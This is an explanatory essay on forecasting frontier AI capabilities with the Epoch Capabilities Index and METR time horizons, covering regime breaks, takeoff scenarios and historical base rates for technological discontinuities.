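# Sudden breaks in frontier AI progress and the forecast without a takeoff

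## What counts as a break in AI progress?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. In 2026, most of them come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers usually forecast what such systems will be able to do by scoring each new model, fitting a line to the scores and extending it. A regime break is a lasting change in how capability grows, after which a line fitted to earlier data no longer predicts later data. Growth may speed up, which makes the forecast too low, or it may level off or stop for a while, which makes the forecast too high.

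A forecaster's centre case is their middle projection. Many forecasters use a no-takeoff case, in which AI keeps improving at about its measured pace and its help with research does not set off self-sustaining acceleration. How safe that choice is depends on how likely breaks are and on what the trend line measures.

### Two measures of the frontier

A single test cannot follow progress for long, because models soon score close to full marks on it. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, gets round this by combining many tests. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges results from 41 benchmarks, the field's word for standard tests, into one score per model. Behind it stands a formula from educational testing:

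expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the model should score 50%.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has an ECI of 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes: 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. Under the formula, a model with an ECI of 150 has an expected score of 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. In practice, Epoch starts from the known scores and estimates every model's capability (C) and every benchmark's difficulty (D) and slope (α) together. Two models that never took the same test can therefore share a scale, provided other models link the tests. The units are arbitrary, since Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130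 and GPT-5 at 150. A gain of 10 points a year is therefore meaningful only when compared with another rate, such as a later gain of 20 points a year.

The slopes also explain why a leap on one benchmark is poor evidence of a break. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. At that steady pace, the climb from 20% to 80% would take just under a year on ARC-AGI and about two and a half years on WeirdML.

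METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for risks from autonomous behaviour, measures models by their time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the human time. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

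In METR's example, GPT-5's success rate falls to 50% on tasks that take a person about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. The 2 hours 17 minutes measures task difficulty, not how long GPT-5 can work alone. GPT-5 is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

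The measure is also rough. The suite holds about 230 tasks from some 80 families, by METR's count (2026), and too few of them are long. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, or about three and a half doublings. Errors tend to shift the estimates for all models in the same direction, so comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the individual values. Since May 2026, though, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure could easily miss a break beyond that point.

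### Why steady doubling makes a straight line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the horizon, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a horizon of 30 minutes would grow to one hour after seven months, then to two, four and eight hours at the same interval. On an ordinary chart, the gains are half an hour, one hour, two hours and four hours, so the curve seems to shoot up even though the doubling time has not changed.

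A logarithmic chart gives every doubling the same height. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d), and so log₂ H = log₂ H₀ + t/d,

which is a straight line with slope 1/d. A steeper straight line means a shorter doubling time. A line that curves upwards means that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking, and a line that bends down means that it is growing.

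The ECI needs no such conversion because its points already behave like steps on a log scale. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon when the index launched. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, found that its capability estimate accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon among models with both scores.

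### Four shapes

Take an invented index of this kind that stands at 100 and gains 10 points a year. Something happens after year 2.

| Year | No break | Jump in level | Change of slope | Flattening | Stop and restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | 130 | 150 | 140 | 125 | 120 |
| 4 | 140 | 160 | 160 | 127 | 120 |
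| 5 | 150 | 170 | 180 | 128 | 130 |

The literature calls the jump in level a discontinuity, meaning a single advance far above the earlier trend. Its size is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, the unit that the research group AI Impacts uses in its history of technologies. Here the extra 20 points are worth two years. A jump only partly meets the definition of a regime break, because the old trend line is 20 points too low for every later value but still gives the correct yearly gain. After a change of slope, the old line's error grows every year.

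A plateau is a lasting fall in the rate of progress caused by technical, physical or financial limits, and the flattening column shows its usual shape. A freeze is a halt or sharp slowing of development that people choose or impose, here after a serious incident. A ten-year freeze would produce the same flat line as a plateau, but people could decide to end it, which they can't do with a shortage of electricity or data. In the table, growth resumes at the old pace after the freeze, which leaves the index permanently two years behind. If researchers kept working on ideas during the halt, the index might instead catch up with its old line, and the forecast would face a delay rather than a lasting break. Outsiders would also see a flat stretch and then a jump if companies stopped releasing models but kept training them.

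Takeoff is a period in which AI systems speed up their own improvement so much that each gain brings the next one sooner. A single change of slope is not a takeoff, because the pace in that column goes from 10 to 20 and stays there, whereas in a takeoff it would keep rising. Suppose one doubling of the horizon takes eight months and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so that the next two take six months and four and a half. The series sums to 8 / (1 − 0.75) = 32 months, so on paper infinitely many doublings fit into less than three years. Some limit would stop any real process before then, but the arithmetic shows how different the pattern is from fast, steady growth. Whether AI's help with AI research could start such a process is disputed. Globaia, a website that summarises METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, reports that METR called the risk of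 still faster acceleration significant.

An upward curve in the time horizon would not by itself show a break in AI progress. The METR author quoted above thinks there is a good argument that a system as generally able as a person would have an infinite horizon, because no task would be too long for it. If so, the horizon would have to curve upwards at some point even if research moved at a constant speed.

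### Why the first points after a change mislead

A new training technique might add 5 points to the same index at once, after which growth continues at 10 points a year. Alternatively, there might be no jump, but the pace might double to 20 points a year. In both cases, the index would be 10 points above its starting level after six months. The gap between the two would be 5 points after a year and 15 after two years. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, a frontier model of June 2026, is more than 6 points wide, so the uncertainty in a single model's score could hide even the one-year gap.

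Slowdowns are no easier to identify, because the record rises only when someone releases a better model. GPT-5 set it at 150.0 in August 2025. Two months later GPT-5 Pro raised it by 0.3 points, compared with the 2.3 expected from the trend of 14 points a year. Six weeks after that, Gemini 3 Pro added another 2.8 points. Between the last two releases, an observer could have declared a plateau or suspected that a company was withholding a better model.

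Ho and colleagues tested how soon a real speed-up could be detected. They simulated benchmark results in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled, then fitted a line with one bend and checked whether the fit recovered the change. With moderate noise and all models speeding up, it recovered the change within two to three months. But on simulated data with no acceleration, the procedure raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend it as a prompt for further investigation, which seems right because, with that error rate, an alarm is weak evidence until other measures also show a speed-up.

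Their method placed a bend in the actual record at April 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 0.352 to 0.689 on the paper's own scale, a factor of 1.95. Epoch links the speed-up to reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these that September. This looks like a change of slope, and the later points have mostly supported that reading. But *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after METR updated its estimates in early 2026, predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward, the method behind reasoning models) takes up a sizable fraction of the computing budget. If so, the 2024 change would turn out to have been a jump in level spread over two or three years.

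Early data are even less useful for predicting a plateau. Growth that eventually levels off often follows an S-shaped curve, and the lower part of that curve looks like steady doubling. Small differences in the early data would therefore greatly change the estimated ceiling, so METR does not fit such curves to its horizons.

### Capability and its effects

A break in AI capabilities need not coincide with a break in their economic effects or in the level of risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), separates technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society. Forecasts for these can differ widely. In a large survey of AI researchers cited in the study, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour.

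The effects of AI can show a break even when its capabilities improve smoothly. The METR author points out that some work is worth handing over only when the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. An employer might therefore ignore years of steady gains and then switch within months. Risk can also rise suddenly. If an attack on a computer network has ten steps that must all work, and each independently succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time, and at 99%, about 90%.

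The reverse also happens, because a doubled horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over. The system may need help half as often, but its failures are likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix. Price also matters, and the ECI leaves it out. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own results for GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November 2026, put the model 5.2 points ahead of its predecessor on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. A fall in cost like that could change who uses AI without changing the capability trend.

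Some abilities have no earlier trend against which to measure a break. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works for tasks that models already do with minimal competence and fails for tasks they cannot yet do. His example is computer scientist Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do, which omits programming, mathematics and question answering. This is a fair warning against treating a smooth index as a complete account of progress, though it gives forecasters little help in predicting when the next surprise will come.

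### What "centre" means

The phrase "centre case" is ambiguous until the forecaster says which statistic it refers to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives four scenarios for when a milestone arrives: 2 years with a takeoff (5% likely), 5 years with steady progress (40%), 7 years with a freeze (25%), and 20 years with a plateau (30%).

The mode, or most likely outcome, is 5 years. This is the steady progress scenario, which is still less likely than not to happen. The median, the time by which the chance of arrival reaches one half, is 7 years, because takeoff and steady progress together have only a 45% probability. The mean, which weights each date by its probability, is almost 10 years, because the plateau scenario raises it. All three are valid summaries of the same beliefs. If there were any chance that the milestone never arrived, the mean would be undefined, but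 the median would still exist as long as that chance was below one half.

A forecast without a takeoff still predicts fast change. AI can help with research in this forecast, as it already does, as long as that help isn't self-reinforcing. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it ranked second among the 151 models that Epoch then tracked. By late November 2026, it ranked 44th of 242, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 35-fold in three years. If it doubles every four months, roughly the pace that Ho and colleagues' conversion implies, it grows about 500-fold.

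## What does the forecast without a takeoff predict?

The simplest forecast without a takeoff starts from the latest score on an index and adds the usual yearly gain. The forecaster has to choose a starting value and a stretch of past data for calculating the usual gain, and the second choice matters more.

### The ECI in late 2028

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, holds the ECI record with a score of 174, five points above the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2, but it ranks second to Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

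The trend since September 2024 is 14 points a year. Epoch AI also gives about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from about 8 before. Two more years at 14 or 15 points would take the record from 174 to 202 or 204 in November 2028.

Starting from Fable 5.2's score may make the forecast too high, though. A line that rises 14 points a year from Claude Fable 5's 162.5 in June 2026 reaches only 168 by November, six points below Fable 5.2. The forecast should start from the line if that gap comes from measurement error or one unusually good release, and from Fable 5.2's score if the gap is a lasting jump. The line is the more cautious choice, because the score is "just one data point", as Bogaart and colleagues point out, and record-setters are more likely than other models to have been lucky. The table gives the ECI in November 2028 for both starting points.

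| Yearly gain | Source of the rate | From 168 (trend line) | From 174 (latest record) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Non-reasoning models | 180 | 186 |
| 8 | Frontier before April 2024 | 184 | 190 |
| 14 | Frontier since September 2024 | 196 | 202 |
| 15 | Frontier since April 2024 | 198 | 204 |

At recent rates of progress, the forecast without a takeoff puts the index at around 200. The gain of 28 to 30 points is about the same as the gain from GPT-4 in March 2023 (126) to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 (155). The forecast is more sensitive to the assumed rate, which changes it by up to 18 points, than to the starting value, which changes it by 6.

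A score of 200 is harder to translate into results on particular tests. In forecasts for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that an ECI of 169 corresponds to about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Astra, now at 169, scored 98% on the harder fourth tier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. One reason for the gap may be that a single score hides uneven abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, with an overall score of 166 from before Epoch's latest revision.

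Computer use leaves more room for improvement. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of tasks on a computer desktop, OpenAI reports 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6% for Astra, and Lee puts the two models four ECI points apart. If Epoch's formula applied to this test, those results would imply a slope of about 0.08 and a score of about 97% for a model with an ECI of 202. Two results are too few to fit a curve reliably, but the published slope and difficulty for WeirdML also give a high score, 99%. Such a model would get close to full marks on most of today's tests, so Epoch would need harder ones to measure it.

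### The time horizon at the end of 2027

If the longest 50% horizon doubles every 131 days, it will reach about 390 hours by the end of 2027. METR put it at 16 hours or more on 8 May 2026. The 602 days from then to the end of 2027 allow 602 / 131 = 4.6 doublings, and 16 × 2^4.6 is about 390. The 131-day doubling time comes from METR's January 2026 update and covers models since 2023. The same update gave 196.5 days for the whole series since 2019 and 89 days for models since 2024.

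| Models behind the trend | Doubling time | Doublings | Horizon at end of 2027 | Working months of 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.1 | about 130 hours | 0.8 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 4.6 | about 390 hours | 2.3 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 6.8 | about 1,740 hours | 10.4 |

The longest of these horizons is 13 times the shortest, although all three start from the same measurement. For an error in that measurement to make as large a difference, the true horizon in May would have to have been more than 200 hours. The wide intervals around METR's estimates do allow for large errors, but an error in the starting value multiplies every later value by the same factor, whereas the effect of the doubling time keeps growing. By the end of 2028, the fastest trend would give a horizon about 60 times as long as the slowest.

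All three results are far above 16 hours, and METR calls its measurements beyond that point unreliable, so it could not use its current tasks to tell which of the three had come true.

The pace could also change along the way. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the horizon will return to doubling every seven months. If the fast pace lasted until the end of 2026 and the horizon then doubled every seven months through 2027, it would reach about 370 hours, close to the figure in the middle row.

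*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post by a researcher who works on METR's measure, makes a similar extrapolation with doubling times of four and seven months. The faster trend reaches a time horizon of one working month by the end of 2027, and the slower one by the end of 2029. Requiring a stricter success rate of 80% delays the first date by a few months and the second by about a year. The researcher expects future models to follow the faster trend more closely, but advises against extending either trend much beyond one working month, because by then AI may be automating significant parts of AI research, and limits on computing power might slow growth around 2030.

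By that advice, the 1,740 hours shouldn't be read literally. The figure assumes that AI systems could become able to do month-long and then ten-month projects without speeding up the research that improves them. That assumption is much easier to accept at 130 hours. The no-takeoff case is therefore less plausible when it extends a faster trend.

### A three-year forecast from benchmark scores

Ho and colleagues made a longer projection in October 2025. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They estimated every model's capability, then fitted a straight line to only the models that had set a record on release. The line rises by 0.55 capability units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-5 stood at 2.65 units, and three more years of growth would put the frontier at about 4.4 in October 2028.

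These units convert into ECI points because Epoch later fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.81 units) at 130 and GPT-5 (2.65 units) at 150, so one unit equals about 24 points. In ECI points, the forecast is a rise of about 13 points a year to roughly 192, below the 196 to 204 from the later data.

The choice of time window explains part of that gap. The same researchers found a rate of 0.352 before April 2024 and 0.689 after it, and the rate of 0.55 falls between the two. The forecast for October 2028 would be 4.7 units (an ECI of about 199) with the later rate alone, and 3.7 units (about 175) with the earlier one. Fable 5.2 has almost reached 175 two years early.

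Ho and colleagues also translate their forecast into a time horizon. They used about 60% of the models that METR had measured to fit a formula, and checked it on the rest:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Ho and colleagues forecast 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. For a capability (C) of 4.4, the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks counted round the clock or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The paper therefore appears to count weeks round the clock, so 17 of them would be well over a year of working time. Ho and colleagues call the forecast naive because it doesn't account for what drives the trend. They say that slower growth in computing power and AI's own contribution to research could both disrupt it.

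### Why steady progress is in the middle

Despite these weaknesses, a straight line is a good starting point, partly because frontier progress combines many separate advances. In Epoch AI's data, 13 reasoning models from three companies set records between September 2024 and June 2026. The 12 gains from one record to the next averaged 2.2 points and typically differed from that average by 1.5 points, or about 70%. If such gains are independent, large and small ones partly cancel, and the total of 12 varies by only about 20%. A forecaster can then predict the total fairly well without knowing what any single advance will be.

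The inputs to AI development have also grown at a fairly regular pace. According to *METR Time Horizons*, computing power and the time horizon both historically grew three- to fourfold a year. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

Better algorithms contribute as well. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year even if the computing power used to train each model stayed the same. That is more than half of the total increase, but the estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, so the split between algorithms and computing power is uncertain.

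Both arguments assume that no common shock changes the size of many advances at once. A chip shortage would make many advances smaller, and an AI system that could do most research would make many of them larger. In either case, the gains would no longer be independent, so adding them together would not smooth overall progress.

A forecaster who takes sudden breaks seriously can still use steady progress as the median, because some breaks would raise the result and others would lower it. Cotra's forecasts on Planned Obsolescence work this way. She started from an ECI of 154 and a growth rate of 15.5 points a year, which gave a median of 169 for the end of 2026. Her median for the longest 50% horizon was 24 hours. She also gave a 10% chance to near-full automation of AI research by the same date, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than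 a quarter. She put most of her probability on a year in which nothing too extreme happened, and stated the chance of a takeoff separately. Fable 5.2 has since passed her ECI median, but by an amount that ordinary variation could explain.

### Slower forecasts without a takeoff

Some forecasters expect much slower change than the trend lines imply. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, cited in the RAND study, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The researchers answered before the first reasoning models came out.

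By contrast, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives a median of the end of 2029 for AI that is better than people at over 95% of current intellectual labour. Different definitions and the age of the survey explain part of the gap of about 17 years. But another 20 years at 14 points a year would add 280 points to the ECI. Anyone who still forecasts 2047 must therefore expect progress to slow well before then, or gains on benchmarks to carry over poorly to real occupations.

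In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the forecast without a takeoff. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and distinguish advances in AI methods from the products built on them and from the adoption of those products. On their view, AI's capability can rise quickly while its economic effects take decades, because companies have to reorganise their work around a new tool and, in areas such as medicine, show that it is safe.

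*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a post on the writer Ramez Naam's website, offers some evidence of a gap between AI's performance on tests and at real work. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, it concludes that extrapolated METR horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predicted. The post has little data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail, so the finding may not hold for every leading company.

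If it does hold, it also weakens the case for a takeoff, because a takeoff depends on real research rather than on test scores. Slow adoption is a weaker argument against a takeoff, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research at once, without waiting for hospitals or banks to reorganise.

### Past breaks inside the trend

The main objection to the straight line is that it already contains a regime break. Reasoning models sped up progress in 2024, and a forecaster extending the earlier trend would have missed the speedup. At 8 points a year, a line from GPT-4 Turbo's 127.6 in April 2024 reaches 148 by November 2026, 26 points below Fable 5.2. Ho and colleagues tried a similar test with data up to September 2024. Their line was slightly below the actual scores over the following year, and every model that raised the frontier in that time was a reasoning model.

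The record therefore doesn't support the idea that progress is steady because nothing unusual happens. Extending the rate of 14 points a year assumes that the last break was permanent and that the next few years will bring either no more breaks or breaks that cancel out. The doubling time of 196.5 days comes from a longer window and averages the years before and after the change, so a forecast based on it implies that growth will slow from its recent pace.

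The objection matters less over short periods. The 2024 break roughly doubled the slope but did not start a continuous acceleration. If another break of that size began immediately, the frontier would gain 56 points in two years instead of 28. If growth fell back to the 6 points a year of non-reasoning models, the frontier would gain 12. Starting from the latest record, the ECI in November 2028 would be 230 with another break, 186 with the slower growth, and 202 in the no-takeoff case.

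## How often does a technology jump ahead of its trend?

The 2024 break changed the slope of AI progress, but a forecast can also fail because several years of gains arrive at once. At 14 ECI points a year, a jump equal to two years of progress would raise the forecast for November 2028 by 28 points, the same increase as doubling the yearly gain for two years. Frontier AI's record is too short to show how often such jumps happen, so forecasters look to older technologies.

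The main evidence is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by Katja Grace and three colleagues, who kept extending it until 2020. They found ten events that clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once, and 53 smaller or less certain ones.

### Turning a jump into years

The researchers started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped ahead of their trends. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the suggestions came from personal contacts, questions on Facebook and Quora, image searches for abrupt graphs, and a public bounty. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reports that the bounty paid $50 to $500 for a strong example. The team set aside many suggestions because it couldn't find historical data for them. It completed 21 case studies that covered 38 trends.

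For each new value in a trend, the team compared the gain with what earlier progress predicted:

jump in years = (new value − previous value) / earlier gain per year − years elapsed

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been gaining 2 a year, and is now at 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but it took five, so the jump is 95 years. Because the elapsed years are subtracted, a long standstill followed by a catch-up does not count as a jump.

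AI Impacts recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. A jump counted as robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new value to stand out from it.

Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, illustrate the calculation. Physicists discovered them in 1911, and for decades the highest temperature at which any material superconducted rose by about 0.41 kelvin (K) a year. The accepted theory seemed to rule out anything above roughly 30 K. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 K, and a year later a related one did so at 93 K. That 58 K increase equals about 141 years of progress at the earlier rate (58 / 0.41). Subtracting the year that had passed gives 140 years, the figure in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*.

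The record then rose by 5.7 K a year, about 14 times the old rate. At that pace, the same 58 K would take only ten years. The jump looks enormous partly because progress before it was slow.

### The ten largest clear jumps

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
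| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
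| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Of the other 53 events, Grace (2020) counts only five as robust, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa. Each of the five jumped between ten and a hundred years ahead of its trend. The remaining 48 departed from trends so noisy or sparse that the departure was not clearly remarkable.

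A technology's fame is a poor guide to whether it jumped ahead of its trend. The team found no break from trend in US syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived, because deaths were already falling fast. Particle accelerators and the capacity of transatlantic cables also improved fairly smoothly.

The size of a jump can depend heavily on the curve a researcher draws through the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a steady trend in warship size. But warship growth had been accelerating, and extending that acceleration shrinks the lead to 11 or 13 years. A jump also need not be followed by faster progress. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for four decades.

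More often, though, jumps and changes of slope went together. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees AI progress jump ahead of its trend should not simply shift the trend line up and assume the same slope.

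### What base rate can a forecaster use?

AI Impacts found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of the 38 trends it studied, or 32%. That share is almost certainly too high for technology in general, because the team was looking for jumps when it chose the trends. AI Impacts calls its result a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends.

Converting the result into a chance per year is harder. The average trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which implies a chance of about 0.2% over two years. But some trends include centuries or even millennia of poor data, which lowers the yearly figure.

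A forecaster could also count records instead of years. About 1.4% of new data points in the study were large, robust jumps. Reasoning models raised the ECI record 12 times between September 2024 and June 2026, so this method gives a 1 − 0.986^12, or 16%, chance of at least one large, robust jump in that period. That is surely much too high, because AI companies set records every couple of months, usually by a small step. The two methods' estimates differ by a factor of about 80, even though both use the same study.

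The study's threshold is a bigger problem than either conversion. At the current pace, a century of progress would be 1,400 ECI points, and even ten years would be 140, almost five times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 Pro. A two-year jump would ruin a forecast for 2028, but it would be too small for the study to count.

Neither of its two AI cases showed a jump of more than ten years. One was the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and the other was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the boom in deep learning. AlexNet was a few years ahead of its trend, but that trend covered only two years of earlier data. Grace writes that chess progress was so smooth that a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. One jump of that size in 34 years works out at about 3% a year, or 6% over two years. A single case can't support a precise rate,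 but a few per cent a year is a more useful starting point for AI than the 0.1% for jumps of 100 years.

### The gap between apes and humans

Some researchers think a jump in AI is more likely than history suggests. Their arguments do not depend on AI improving itself, which is a separate way progress could become sudden.

One argument for sudden jumps in AI comes from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees separated recently in evolutionary terms and have similar brains, yet only humans developed science and came to dominate the planet. If a small biological change had such large effects, a small change to an AI system might too.

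The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disputed this in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*, which Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* treats as the leading recent defence of gradual progress. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* summarises his reply that evolution selects for fitness and produces intelligence only when it improves fitness. Chimpanzees are therefore bad at science partly because evolution did not select them for it. AI developers, by contrast, deliberately train systems to be useful, so a system somewhat below human level should already be quite valuable. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the "changing selection pressures argument".

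AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* adds that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language and the ability to build on one another's discoveries. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.)

AI's development so far fits Christiano's account better, because companies already pay for systems that still fail at many things people do easily. But his reply predicts smooth progress only in abilities that developers are already trying to improve. When they turn to one they have neglected, gains could come quickly, as they did when companies began to train models to reason at length. That shift roughly doubled the rate of progress but produced nothing like the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

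### A missing insight

Another argument is that today's AI lacks some fairly simple idea, and that whoever finds it will move far ahead of the trend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, compares such a jump to the invention of the nuclear bomb, which had no slightly weaker version before it to serve as a warning.

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) gives a detailed version. Byrnes believes that large language models, the technology behind current frontier systems, will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of learning algorithm with a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His evidence is that the human brain's design fits into a small genome, yet the brain has learned to farm, program computers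 and build rockets without any redesign.

Byrnes thinks that once such an algorithm did anything impressive, researchers would need between zero and 30 person-years to turn it into superintelligence. That would take two years at most, and possibly no time if a single training run went all the way to superintelligence. He also guesses that training a human-level system would need only about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card provides. On this view, self-improvement might shorten the last stage, but the jump would happen without it.

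He considers two objections in the style of Christiano:

- If such a powerful algorithm existed, someone would probably have found it already. Byrnes admits that very profitable breakthroughs rarely lie undiscovered for years, but points to wheels on suitcases as an exception. He also notes that mathematicians can search for decades for a proof that looks elegant once they have it.
- Developers could use an AI system's advantages, such as speed and the ability to run many copies, before it reached human level. These would make up for its weaknesses, so progress would be gradual. Byrnes replies that something would still have to hold the system back after it became impressive, and he can't see what that would be.

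His second answer is less convincing. Nobody has invented the algorithm yet, so being unable to identify a bottleneck in it is weak evidence that there isn't one. In a comment on the Alignment Forum version of *Foom and doom 1*, a reader points out that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, and still took years of research to reach their present level. The reader adds that developers might combine the new method with language models, which would make the transition smoother.

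The historical record somewhat supports the argument. Nuclear weapons and the new superconductors both followed surprising discoveries in basic science, although Grace is unsure whether such discoveries are especially likely to cause jumps. Her account of the bomb also weakens Yudkowsky's comparison, because nuclear weapons were thousands of times more powerful by weight than earlier explosives but did not clearly provide more explosive power per dollar.

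AI Impacts replies more generally that people have invented many simple things and few of them caused jumps. It wrote this when it had verified only about five jumps and considered the base rate "extremely low". By 2020, Grace had concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common, which somewhat weakens the reply.

Byrnes's scenario is hard to test with the ECI, because steady gains by language models would be no evidence about a rival method that had not yet produced anything useful. For a two-year forecast, his timeline matters more. In 2025 he guessed that AGI was probably 5 to 25 years away, so even he would put most of the danger after 2028.

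### Thresholds

A skill can also improve steadily but become useful all at once, as flight did for crossing the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record that ocean liners set in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But no plane could fly far enough until 1919, and by then planes had been getting faster for 16 years. The first to cross non-stop was about four times as fast as the best liner.

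Intercontinental missiles entered the record in a similar way. They coast for most of their flight, so they have to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. The fastest plane in the record flew at 288 knots. Grace points out that someone who had followed rocket speeds could have predicted the jump. When AI can't yet finish a task, forecasters can likewise look for steady progress in parts of it.

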